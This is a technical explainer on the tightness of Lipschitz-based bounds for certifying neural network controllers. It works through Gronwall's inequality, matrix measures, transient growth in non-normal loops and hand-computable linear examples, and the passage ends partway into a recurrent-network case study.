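# Tightness of Lipschitz-based bounds for certifying neural network controllers

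## Closed loops, Lipschitz constants and Gronwall's inequality

A neural network controller is a trained network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the height and climb rate of an aircraft, and sets the system's input, such as the elevator angle, usually many times a second. Certifying the controller means proving that the system stays out of dangerous states from every starting condition in some range. One way to do this is to bound how fast neighbouring runs of the system can separate. The bounds that take the least computation come from Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Multiplying these constants, layer by layer through the network and step by step through time, gives an upper limit on how much the gap between two runs can grow. This limit is often far larger than any growth that actually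 occurs. The tightness of a bound is how close it is to the largest separation that can occur, and a valid bound that is not tight may be too large to prove anything.

### The closed loop and the safety question

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by a differential equation,

x' = f(x, u),

in which x is the state (a list of n numbers), u is the input and x' is the rate of change of x. The controller is a function π that picks the input from the state, u = π(x). Plant and controller together form the closed loop,

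x' = F(x) = f(x, π(x)).

A controller running on a computer updates the input only at sampling instants, so the discrete-time model x(k+1) = g(x(k), π(x(k))) is often more accurate. Here g gives the state after one sampling period with the input held constant.

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, define safety using a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a time limit T. The loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set enters the unsafe set before T. Equivalently, the reachable set, meaning all states the loop can occupy at a given time, must not intersect the unsafe set at any time up to T. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, frame the verification of neural controllers the same way, requiring the proof to hold for all initial states in the set.

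The initial set normally contains infinitely many states, and each simulation starts from only one. A bound on how far trajectories separate lets one simulation certify a whole ball of states. Suppose that trajectories starting within a distance r of each other are never more than M(t)·r apart at time t. If the simulated trajectory from the centre of a ball of radius r always stays further than M(t)·r from the unsafe set, the whole ball is safe. Covering the initial set with enough such balls certifies all of it. If M is ten times too large, the balls may have to be ten times smaller, and covering the same set in n dimensions then takes about 10^n times as many.

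### Norms, Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

We measure distance with a norm. The Euclidean norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. Other norms, such as the largest absolute entry, give different values for the quantities below. For a given vector norm, the matrix norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the Euclidean case, this is the largest singular value of A. It follows that ‖AB‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖, with equality only when B maps some vector that it stretches the most to a direction that A also stretches the most.

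A function h has Lipschitz constant L on a region if ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every x and y in that region. Any larger number also qualifies, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, reserve the name for the smallest such number, which is the true constant that other estimates approximate. The constant is global if the region is the whole space and local otherwise. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the local constant for any pair of input and output norms. A local constant never exceeds the global one and may be far smaller, but it applies to a control loop only while the trajectories remain in the region, which must be proved separately.

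For a differentiable function the constant comes from the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of all partial derivatives at x. Integrating along the straight line from x to x + r gives an exact formula,

h(x + r) − h(x) = (∫₀¹ J(x + s r) ds) r,

so on a convex region the true Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖. Many networks use the activation function ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which has a kink at zero, and there the derivative does not exist. A Lipschitz function is still differentiable almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis therefore use the generalised Jacobian, which fills in the missing points with the limits of nearby Jacobians and all averages of those limits. They also show how software can go wrong at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is just x, with slope 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0, because it takes the slope of ReLU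 at zero to be 0. For all networks outside a set of measure zero, they prove, the chain rule does return a member of the generalised Jacobian.

The supremum is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. Jordan and Dimakis prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory and for two common non-Euclidean norms, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the constant within a factor that grows almost linearly with network size. Guarantees for large networks therefore have to use an upper bound on the constant.

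### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound takes a few lines. Each layer of the network computes Wa + b from its input a, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and every layer but the last then applies ReLU to each entry. Feed two inputs a and a′ into one layer. The bias cancels from the difference, which leaves W(a − a′), with norm at most ‖W‖‖a − a′‖. The ReLU cannot enlarge this, since |max(0, p) − max(0, q)| ≤ |p − q| for any two numbers. One layer thus multiplies distances by at most ‖W‖, and K layers give

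L_π ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

The same argument covers tanh, the sigmoid and any other activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in size.

Equality would require the directions to line up at every layer. At a given input, a ReLU layer acts as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, which has limited ability to turn a vector towards the direction that the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case with random directions and one dominant direction per weight matrix, Scaman and Virmaux find that the product exceeds a sharper upper bound by a factor of about 3.14 per activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight matrices. They present this as the best improvement one can hope for, since the directions of successive layers in real networks are not independent.

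Misaligned directions explain only part of the overestimate. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite reports that the layer product, which they call the trivial bound, is too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰, and they build toy networks that isolate the causes. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product is a million, but the true constant is 0 because the outer ReLU never receives a positive input. Biases also matter, even though they dropped out of the derivation, because they determine whether the neurons of a layer are steep at the same input or at different ones. Kuang and colleagues construct networks in which changing only the biases moves the true constant from zero up to the order of the product.

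The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. Since ReLU(λa) = λ ReLU(a) for positive λ, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged but can make the product arbitrarily large. Removing this excess takes little computation. On a three-layer digit-recognition network, Kuang and colleagues lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for a good rescaling. A method that uses semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices) gave a bound of 17.88 in nearly five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved a little over half of that improvement.

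A smaller input region can also tighten the certified Lipschitz constant. A ReLU neuron that stays on one side of its kink throughout the region has a fixed slope, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) proves that narrower slope ranges never loosen the constant.

The product of the weight matrices' norms is still used despite its faults, partly because it is easy to limit during training. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, trains a model of a simulated robot's motion and, after every update, scales down any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a preset limit. The product of these limits then bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

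### From one time step to many

The step map g of the discrete-time loop has a Lipschitz constant L_x in the state, with the input fixed, and a constant L_u in the input, with the state fixed. Take two states x and y, and add and subtract g(y, π(x)):

‖g(x, π(x)) − g(y, π(y))‖ ≤ ‖g(x, π(x)) − g(y, π(x))‖ + ‖g(y, π(x)) − g(y, π(y))‖.

Only the state differs within the first term on the right, so that term is at most L_x‖x − y‖. Only the input differs within the other, which is therefore at most L_u‖π(x) − π(y)‖, and so at most L_u L_π‖x − y‖. One step multiplies the distance by no more than L_x + L_u L_π. After k steps,

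‖x(k) − y(k)‖ ≤ (L_x + L_u L_π)^k ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

A feedback controller generally counteracts the plant's drift. If A and B are the Jacobians of g in the state and the input, and K is the Jacobian of π, then the closed loop has Jacobian A + BK. In a well-designed loop, BK cancels the part of A that would otherwise cause growth. The derivation above replaces ‖A + BK‖ with ‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖K‖, which ignores this cancellation. As a result, if L_x is 1 or more, the bound can never show that trajectories approach each other, whatever the controller does. A controller that reacts more strongly also has a larger L_π, so improving the loop can make the bound worse.

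### Gronwall's inequality

In continuous time there are no separate steps to multiply, and the corresponding tool is an inequality that Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved in 1919. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of F, the right-hand side of the closed loop. (The add-and-subtract argument works for f as it did for g, so L can be the plant's constant in the state plus L_π times its constant in the input.) Write d(t) for the distance between two trajectories x(t) and y(t). Integrating the differential equation for each and subtracting gives

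d(t) ≤ d(0) + L ∫₀ᵗ d(s) ds.

Call the right-hand side R(t). Its derivative is L·d(t), which is at most L·R(t), so the quantity e^(−Lt) R(t) can never increase. At time zero it equals d(0). Hence R(t) ≤ e^(Lt) d(0), and because d(t) ≤ R(t),

d(t) ≤ e^(Lt) d(0).

This is the Gronwall bound, which is the limit of the discrete bound as the steps get shorter. A step of length h that moves x to x + hF(x) has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + hL, so t/h steps have constant at most (1 + hL)^(t/h), which tends to e^(Lt) as h shrinks.

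Real loops also suffer disturbances: a gust, an error in the model, a difference between the network and the controller it imitates. Let the trajectory y obey y' = F(y) + w(t), with ‖w(t)‖ never above δ. The derivative of R is now at most L·R(t) + δ. Multiplying by e^(−Lt) and integrating gives

d(t) ≤ e^(Lt) d(0) + (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

Even two trajectories with the same start can now separate exponentially, as far as the bound is concerned.

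The disturbance term also appears outside control. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* for image generators that produce a picture by following a learned velocity field for one unit of time. If the field is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the error at the end is at most ε(e^L − 1)/L, and a further constant converts this into a bound on the change in a quality score. They describe the resulting guarantee as loose, but its dependence on the constants as "essentially tight". These descriptions are consistent because the equation x' = Lx attains the Gronwall bound exactly, so the formula can't be improved for the class of all systems with Lipschitz constant L. The equation x' = −Lx belongs to the same class, but its trajectories converge, so the best possible bound for the class can still be very poor for the particular system being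 certified.

### The matrix measure and the state-transition matrix

What separates x' = Lx from x' = −Lx is a sign, which the norm discards. The matrix measure, also known as the logarithmic norm, keeps it:

μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix I + hA carries a deviation forward over a short time h, so μ(A) is the greatest instantaneous growth rate of any deviation under A. It is negative when all deviations shrink. *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* (Kapela and Zgliczynski, 2007) traces the definition to independent work by Dahlquist and Lozinskii in 1958, and proves from the triangle inequality that μ(A) lies between −‖A‖ and ‖A‖. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 (*Modeling collective behaviors*, 2018). The matrix of an undamped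 oscillator, x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁, has ‖A‖ = 1 and μ(A) = 0.

The choice of norm matters more for the measure μ(A) than for the ordinary matrix norm, because it can change the sign of μ(A). In every norm, μ(A) is at least the largest real part of the eigenvalues of A. If all those real parts are negative, the system is stable, but μ(A) can still be positive in some norms. At least one norm makes it negative, and *Criterion for robustness of global asymptotic stability to perturbations* (2019) constructs one by solving AᵀH + HA = −2I for the matrix H and measuring length by the square root of xᵀHx. In that norm, μ(A) equals −1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of H.

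The measure can replace L in Gronwall's inequality. By the mean-value formula, the difference of two trajectories obeys a linear equation exactly, with a matrix that averages the Jacobian of F along the segment between them. The measure of an average is at most the largest measure in the region. Kapela and Zgliczynski therefore obtain the disturbance bound with L replaced by l, the largest value of μ over a convex region that contains both trajectories. If l is negative, the disturbance term levels off at δ/|l| instead of growing exponentially. However, the region must be found before l can be computed. Their algorithm begins every time step by finding a rough enclosure of all trajectories, and even for a perturbed oscillator their implementation could not find one once the step exceeded 0.8.

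A finer estimate follows a single trajectory x(t) and asks what happens to a very small deviation z from it. To first order the deviation obeys the linearised equation z' = A(t)z, where A(t) is the Jacobian of F at x(t). The state-transition matrix Φ(t, s) carries a deviation at time s to its value at time t. It satisfies the same equation, dΦ/dt = A(t)Φ, and starts from the identity, Φ(s, s) = I. In discrete time it is simply the product of the Jacobians along the trajectory, latest on the left, and so its norm is at most the product of their norms, each of which is at most L_x + L_u L_π. The continuous version has one more rung:

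‖Φ(t, 0)‖ ≤ exp(∫₀ᵗ μ(A(s)) ds) ≤ exp(∫₀ᵗ ‖A(s)‖ ds) ≤ e^(Lt).

The step on the left is Coppel's inequality, which *Exponential stability of systems of vector delay differential equations* (2021) uses to show that a system is exponentially stable whenever the measure stays below some fixed negative number. The inequality holds because, over a time h, the norm of the deviation grows by a factor of at most ‖I + hA(t)‖, up to terms that vanish faster than h, so its logarithm increases at a rate of at most μ(A(t)). The remaining steps use μ(A) ≤ ‖A‖ and the global bound L on the norm of the Jacobian.

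Of these quantities, ‖Φ‖ is the most faithful to the trajectory, but it describes only infinitesimal deviations. A sound bound must be proven for every state in a region of nonzero size, which requires bounding the remainder, and a Lipschitz constant for the network is not enough to do this. Younger bounds the remainder for a deviation Δ by ½β‖Δ‖², where β is a Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, and notes that a smoothed activation can have Lipschitz constant 1 while its curvature grows without limit as the smoothing narrows.

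### How to measure tightness

The tightness ratio is a certified upper bound divided by the true value. A ratio of 1 means the bound is exact, and a higher ratio means it is conservative. The true value is seldom available, so in practice the denominator is the largest value found by simulation or search. This is a lower bound on the true value, because the worst case is at least as bad as any pair of trajectories found. A high ratio may therefore mean that the certified bound is loose or that the search stopped too early.

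Searching for the worst case closely resembles what Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, the search for an initial state whose trajectory violates the specification. Falsification need not be exhaustive and requires less of the model, but failing to find a violation does not prove that the specification holds. Better methods are available for small problems. Scaman and Virmaux use a grid search as their baseline when the input has about five dimensions or fewer. Jordan and Dimakis wrote an exact method, LipMIP, largely to provide a reference for judging other estimators. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

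A ratio also needs a stated time horizon, because the overstatement compounds. A bound that overstates growth by a factor of 1.1 at each step overstates it by a factor of about 117 over fifty steps.

The bound (L_x + L_u L_π)^k can be loose for several reasons. Bounding L_π by the product of the layer norms treats the layers' worst-case directions as aligned. Adding L_x and L_u L_π ignores any cancellation between the effects of the plant and the controller. Raising the sum to the power k treats the worst-case directions as aligned across time steps too. Each constant comes from the worst state in a region, even if no trajectory reaches that state. All of these constants also depend on the choice of norm.

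## Two linear systems where every bound can be computed by hand

In a linear system, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the trajectories. The state-transition matrix is therefore the same along every trajectory, and its norm is exactly the largest factor by which a deviation of any size can grow. This means the denominator of the tightness ratio is known, which is rare for neural control loops. Both systems below have two states and trajectories that do not diverge, yet the simplest bounds give growth factors in the thousands or trillions.

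### An oscillator in continuous time

Fan and Mitra use the system x₁' = 3x₂, x₂' = −x₁ to show how a poor choice of coordinates loosens a bound. Its matrix is A = [[0, 3], [−1, 0]]. AᵀA is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so the singular values of A are 1 and 3, and ‖A‖ = 3. The Gronwall bound is therefore e^(3t), which is about 1.07 × 10^13 at t = 10.

The exact answer takes two lines. Differentiating the first equation gives x₁'' = −3x₁, an oscillation with angular frequency √3. Writing c and s for the cosine and sine of √3·t, the state-transition matrix is

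Φ(t, 0) = [[c, √3·s], [−s/√3, c]].

The quantity x₁² + 3x₂² is constant, because its derivative is 6x₁x₂ − 6x₁x₂ = 0. Every deviation therefore moves around an ellipse that is √3 times as long as it is wide. A deviation that starts at (0, 1) reaches (√3, 0) at t ≈ 0.91, and no deviation grows by more than this factor of √3 ≈ 1.73. At t = 10 the norm of Φ is 1.731, close to its maximum, so the Gronwall bound is too large by a factor of about 6 × 10^12.

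The matrix norm measures how fast the state moves, regardless of direction. At (0, 1) the velocity is (3, 0), which is three times as long as the state but at right angles to it. The distance from the origin therefore isn't changing at that instant, but Gronwall's inequality bounds it as if all of this motion were outward.

The matrix measure counts only the outward part and keeps its sign. The symmetric part of A is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so μ(A) = 1 and the bound falls to e^t. At t = 10 this is about 22,000, still too large by a factor of nearly 13,000. A deviation at angle θ to the x₁ axis grows at the rate sin 2θ, which is 1 at 45° and −1 at 135°. The flow carries every deviation through all four quadrants in turn, and the deviation loses in one quadrant what it gained in the one before. The measure ignores this rotation, so the bound e^t would be tight only if the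 deviation stayed at 45°.

Other norms do worse here. If a vector's length is its largest absolute entry, the matrix measure is the maximum over rows of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries in that row (*$C^r$-Lohner algorithm*, 2007). For A this gives 3, the same as the matrix norm, so the resulting bound is no tighter than Gronwall's.

Stretching one axis turns the ellipse into a circle. Let y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = √3·x₂. Then y₁' = √3·y₂ and y₂' = −√3·y₁, which is a pure rotation. The symmetric part of the new matrix is zero, so its measure is zero and the length of y never changes. Since ‖x‖ ≤ ‖y‖ ≤ √3‖x‖, it follows that

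‖x(t)‖ ≤ ‖y(t)‖ = ‖y(0)‖ ≤ √3‖x(0)‖

for all time. Fan and Mitra obtain the same √3 with a different coordinate matrix, which amounts to this stretch followed by a rotation and a uniform scaling. The deviation that starts at (0, 1) attains the bound, so no smaller constant is valid for all time.

The new coordinates help only when combined with the matrix measure. In these coordinates the matrix still has norm √3, so Gronwall's inequality gives √3·e^(√3·t), about 5.8 × 10^7 at t = 10. No other linear change of coordinates can bring the exponential rate below √3, because the eigenvalues of A remain ±√3·i and a matrix's norm is never smaller than the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue.

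### What a Lipschitz constant alone can establish

The equation x' = Lx with L > 0 attains the bound in Gronwall's inequality, so none of this is a flaw in the inequality's proof. The solutions are x(0)e^(Lt), and the distance between any two of them grows by a factor of exactly e^(Lt) by time t. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the general principle that the solution of a differential equality bounds any solution of the corresponding inequality. For x' = Lx the inequality is already an equality, so the proof introduces no slack.

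The bound with disturbances is also sharp, because the pair x' = Lx and y' = Ly + δ attains it when y starts above x.

Fan and Mitra's oscillator has the same Lipschitz constant as x' = 3x. By t = 10, x' = 3x multiplies deviations by 10^13, while the oscillator never multiplies them by more than 1.73. A bound based only on the Lipschitz constant has to cover both systems, so a tighter bound has to use more information. The matrix measure provides some, but it has the same limitation, since the oscillator has the same measure, 1, as x' = x, which multiplies deviations by e^t.

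### A stable loop in discrete time

The second system is a made-up plant with a one-line controller:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = u, u = 0.5x₂.

The superscript plus marks the value at the next sampling instant. The controller is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 0.5, and none of the slack in the bounds below comes from a neural network.

Bounding the plant and controller separately requires three constants. With the input fixed, the plant's matrix is [[0.5, 1], [0, 0]], so L_x is its norm, √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.118. The input enters with coefficient 1, so L_u = 1, and the controller has L_π = 0.5. One step multiplies distances by at most 1.118 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.618, and twenty steps by at most 1.618^20 ≈ 15,127.

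Substituting the controller into the plant before computing the bound gives the closed-loop matrix M = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]]. The matrix MᵀM has trace 1.5 and determinant 1/16, so its larger eigenvalue is (1.5 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.457, and ‖M‖ is its square root, about 1.207. The bound over twenty steps is now 1.207^20 ≈ 43.

Most of this improvement comes from accounting for direction. The plant's response to a deviation lies along x₁ and the controller's lies along x₂. Because these contributions are at right angles, they combine by Pythagoras' theorem to at most √(1.118² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.225, whereas the first bound added them. In other loops, the contributions can cancel, which the sum also ignores. For example, the one-state plant x⁺ = 1.118x + u has the same L_x and L_u. With u = 0.5x, deviations grow by a factor of 15,127 over twenty steps, which matches the first bound. With u = −0.5x, they shrink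 to 0.618^20 ≈ 6.6 × 10^−5 of their original size, although all three constants are unchanged.

The exact twenty-step growth follows from a pattern in the powers of M:

M^k = 0.5^k · [[1, 2k], [0, 1]], ‖M^k‖ = 0.5^k · (k + √(k² + 1)).

At k = 20 the bracket is 40.02 and 0.5^20 is 9.54 × 10^−7, so the true norm is 3.8 × 10^−5. The bound of 43 is too large by a factor of about a million, and the bound of 15,127 by a factor of 400 million.

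The one-step figure of 1.207 is still correct, because a deviation at 67.5° to the x₁ axis grows by 21% in one step. But that step also turns the deviation to 22.5°, and the next step multiplies its length by 0.866. Raising 1.207 to the twentieth power would give the actual growth only if the deviation were back at 67.5° before every step.

### Non-normal matrices and transient growth

Both eigenvalues of M are 0.5, but the norm of M^20 is about 40 times 0.5^20 because M is not normal, meaning that MMᵀ ≠ MᵀM. The norm of a normal matrix equals the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, so if M were normal, the norm of M^k would be exactly 0.5^k. Relying on eigenvalues can therefore make a loop look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the error that Lipschitz constants introduce.

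The cause is the entry 1 in the upper right corner, through which x₂ drives x₁. *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods* (2026) calls such cascades, in which one stable part drives another, "the simplest non-normal structure". The strength of the coupling doesn't affect the eigenvalues. If the entry were 100 instead of 1, both eigenvalues would still be 0.5, but a deviation in x₂ would grow a hundredfold in the first step.

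Control theorists call this temporary increase transient growth. In M it is mild: the worst-case factor is 1.207 after one step, 1.059 after two and 0.770 after three. Slower decay makes it larger. If 0.9 replaces both 0.5s, the worst-case factor peaks at 3.91 at step 9 and stays above 1 through step 34, even though the loop is stable. A safety proof has to cover this growth because a trajectory can enter the unsafe set before it converges.

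*Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) distinguishes three easily confused properties of such systems: eigenvalues inside the unit circle, a one-step norm above 1, and delayed growth from a particular starting direction. In continuous time, the matrix measure is the largest growth rate at the initial instant. According to the review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026), transient amplification must occur whenever this rate is positive, even if every eigenvalue is negative.

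The Kreiss constant K gives a rough estimate of the peak's height, which a positive measure does not. For a discrete-time matrix M, K is the largest value of (|z| − 1)·‖(zI − M)^(−1)‖ over complex numbers z outside the unit circle. The Kreiss matrix theorem places the peak of ‖M^k‖ between K and e·n·K in n dimensions. For the second system K = 1, so the peak must lie between 1 and 5.4, and its true value is 1.207. Unlike the norm product, this bound does not grow with the number of steps.

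Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, design feedback that keeps K small. Engineers often tune a controller for a nonlinear plant on a linear model that holds near a steady state. One of their reasons for keeping K small is that a large transient can carry the plant out of that region, which may lead to instability or a persistent oscillation.

Transients also determine how far disturbances can push the state. *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a trained controller near its operating point as a linear loop with a fresh disturbance at each step. After k steps, each disturbance has been multiplied by M^k, where M is the closed-loop matrix. In the second system, the norms ‖M^k‖ add up to 5.3 over all k, so disturbances of size at most δ can never push the state more than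 5.3δ from its undisturbed path. The bound computed from the separate constants is about 24,500δ after twenty steps.

### A new metric and its condition number

The stretch that fixed the oscillator also works here. Let y = Px for an invertible matrix P. In the new coordinates the loop has the matrix PMP^(−1), and if its norm is q, then k steps multiply the length of y by at most q^k. Converting from x to y costs a factor of at most ‖P‖, and converting back costs at most ‖P^(−1)‖, so

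‖M^k‖ ≤ ‖P‖‖P^(−1)‖ · q^k.

The product ‖P‖‖P^(−1)‖ is the condition number of P, which measures how unevenly P stretches space. It appears in the bound only once, however many steps follow. Fan and Mitra repeat the change of coordinates for each segment of a nonlinear trajectory, so the condition numbers multiply. Similar weighted norms can tighten the layer product inside a network.

For the second system, replacing x₂ with y₂ = 4x₂ and keeping x₁ unchanged shrinks the coupling from 1 to 0.25. The closed-loop matrix becomes [[0.5, 0.25], [0, 0.5]], with norm 0.640. The coordinate change has condition number 4, so the twenty-step bound is 4 × 0.640^20 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−4. Unlike the two earlier bounds, this one proves that trajectories converge, because its one-step factor is below 1.

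| Method | Factor per step | Condition number | Bound after 20 steps | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and controller separately | 1.618 | 1 | 15,127 | 4.0 × 10^8 |
| Closed-loop matrix | 1.207 | 1 | 43 | 1.1 × 10^6 |
| Closed loop, x₂ scaled by 4 | 0.640 | 4 | 5.4 × 10^−4 | 14 |
| Closed loop, x₂ scaled by 20 | 0.526 | 20 | 5.2 × 10^−5 | 1.36 |
| Exact norm of M^20 | – | – | 3.8 × 10^−5 | 1 |

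A larger scale brings the factor per step closer to 0.5 but raises the condition number, so the best metric depends on the horizon. For a horizon of k steps, the best scale is √(k² − 1), which is almost exactly 20 here. A scale of 1,000 would give a bound of 9.7 × 10^−4, which is worse than the bound from a scale of 4.

No scale gives a factor of exactly 0.5. Dividing M by 0.5 gives [[1, 2], [0, 1]], whose powers grow without limit, so no finite constant C satisfies ‖M^k‖ ≤ C·0.5^k for all k. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for $J$-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) describes the general case, in which the maximal power growth is infinite if such a block has its eigenvalue on the unit circle. For any factor above 0.5, a finite C does exist. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, assume a bound of this kind, a·e^(λk),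 for products of Jacobians along nonlinear trajectories. The constant a ≥ 1 allows for transient growth before the long-run rate λ dominates.

Using eigenvectors as the new coordinates gives a well-known special case. If V is the matrix of eigenvectors and ρ the size of the largest eigenvalue, the bound becomes the condition number of V times ρ^k. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives an example with a condition number of 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, where transient growth that the eigenvalues don't indicate can persist for about 700 steps. This method doesn't apply to M, which has only one independent eigenvector. Lowering the controller's gain from 0.5 to 0.49 produces a second eigenvector, but the two are only 0.01 radians apart and the condition number is 200. The resulting bound after twenty steps is 1.9 × 10^−4, six times the true value.

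Part of this constant factor is unavoidable. If no step increases lengths in the new metric, then ‖M^k‖ never exceeds the condition number, so the condition number must be at least the peak of the transient. The same reasoning in continuous time explains why the oscillator needed a factor of √3. In the variant with 0.9, every metric that removes the growth has a condition number of at least 3.91. A particular metric can still give a larger constant than necessary. At the rate 0.640, the smallest valid constant for the second system is 3.02, but scaling by 4 gives a constant of 4.

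*Endpoint Asymptotics of Optimal Stabilization Prefactors* (2026) treats a closed loop's decay rate and this constant separately. Pole placement, the standard method of choosing feedback to give the eigenvalues prescribed values, sets how fast the loop can decay but does not determine the best constant for that rate.

The choice of bound affects how many simulations a safety proof needs. Suppose simulated trajectories of the second system always stay more than 10 units from the unsafe set. Since no deviation exceeds 1.207 times its initial size, one simulation can certify a ball of initial states with radius 8.3. The closed-loop matrix norm reduces this radius to 0.23 over twenty steps, so covering the same initial set takes about 1,300 times as many balls as the exact calculation. Bounding the plant and controller separately reduces the radius to 0.00066 and takes about 160 million times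 as many. The metric that scales x₂ by 4 takes only about 4.5 times as many.

### One sensitivity for each pair of variables

The slack in the second system has another remedy that needs no new metric. Strong, Surya and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Neural Optimal Control*, compute controllers from recorded data without a model of the plant. For a state that the data do not cover, they take the recorded velocity at another state and bound how much the true velocity can differ from it. They list four kinds of bound, each requiring different knowledge of the plant:

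- A single Lipschitz constant treats all directions alike, and the possible velocities fill a ball.
- One constant per state variable gives a smaller ball when the two states differ mainly in variables that have little effect.
- One constant per velocity component gives a box instead of a ball.
- A sensitivity matrix has an entry L_ij for every pair, which limits how much variable j can change velocity component i. It also gives a box, and a zero entry rules out that influence altogether.

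The fourth kind of bound is the tightest. For the discrete-time loop, an analogous matrix bounds how much each variable can affect each variable one step later. The plant contributes [[0.5, 1], [0, 0]] and the controller [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Their sum is M, so applying the matrix twenty times gives the exact value, 3.8 × 10^−5. This calculation still bounds the plant and controller separately, like the one that gave 15,127, and differs only in recording which variable affects which.

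This works perfectly because M has no negative entries. The oscillator stays bounded only because of its minus sign, which is lost when absolute values are taken. Kapela and Zgliczynski prove the continuous-time version of the entry-by-entry bound, which takes absolute values of only the off-diagonal entries. For the oscillator, the comparison matrix is [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with eigenvalues ±√3, and the bound at t = 10 is about 3.8 × 10^7. That is far below Gronwall's 10^13 but far above the 22,000 from the Euclidean matrix measure. Feedback that stabilises a plant by opposing its motion also depends on signs, so the sensitivity matrix can give very loose bounds for such loops.

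Strong and colleagues compared controllers based on single Lipschitz constants with controllers based on the more detailed sensitivity matrices, using a two-state problem with a known optimal cost of 2.96. With 50 randomly chosen data points, the average cost was 4.10 with single constants and 3.11 with matrices. With 500 points, the costs were 3.22 and 2.97. The matrices made little difference when the 500 points were recorded under the optimal controller (4.67 against 4.62).

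In their simulated lunar lander, even a sensitivity matrix overstates the plant's response. The matrix bounds the changes in horizontal and vertical acceleration at 12 units each per radian of tilt, which gives a single Lipschitz constant of 12√2 ≈ 17. But tilting the lander only rotates its thrust, which limits the combined change to √(9² + 3²) ≈ 9.5 units per radian. The two entries can't both reach 12 at once, and a matrix that bounds each entry separately can't express this.

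Such overestimates made the controllers worse, though gradually. When Strong and colleagues doubled every sensitivity in the two-state problem, the average cost rose by 4 to 34%, depending on the dataset. Quadrupling them raised it by 10 to 61%.

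## A recurrent network unrolled for a hundred steps

A recurrent neural network applies the same weights at every time step and feeds its memory back in as an input. Bounding its sensitivity over many steps is therefore much like bounding a closed loop over many steps, but without a plant to complicate the comparison. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) measured how tight a certified bound stays as the sequence gets longer. Their bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a search could find over a single step, and about 30% above it over long sequences.

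### The network and the quantity to bound

At each step the network updates a list of numbers h, called the hidden state, using the current input x:

h_t = tanh(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b).

The prediction y_t is a linear function of h_t with weight matrix W_out. Unrolling the network, which means writing out N of its steps in sequence, turns it into a feedforward network whose N layers share their weights. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in the final prediction to the combined change in all N inputs and the initial hidden state h_0.

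The bound covers only the final prediction, because stacking all the predictions together can hide a sensitive step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer give a two-step example in which the inputs change by 4 and 3 and the outputs change by 5 and 0. The stacked ratio is 5/5 = 1, but the first output changed by 1.25 times as much as the only input that could affect it. To cover a whole sequence, they compute a separate bound for each length and take the largest.

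The 100 networks in this experiment were trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps. The training objective penalised a recurrent matrix W_h with norm above 1, and training did not stop until the norm was below 1. A deviation in the hidden state therefore shrinks at every step, so even a norm product can't grow exponentially.

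It can still be loose. Let a = ‖W_h‖ and c = ‖W_x‖. Multiplying norms through time and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

L_N ≤ ‖W_out‖ · √(a^(2N) + c²(1 + a² + … + a^(2N−2))).

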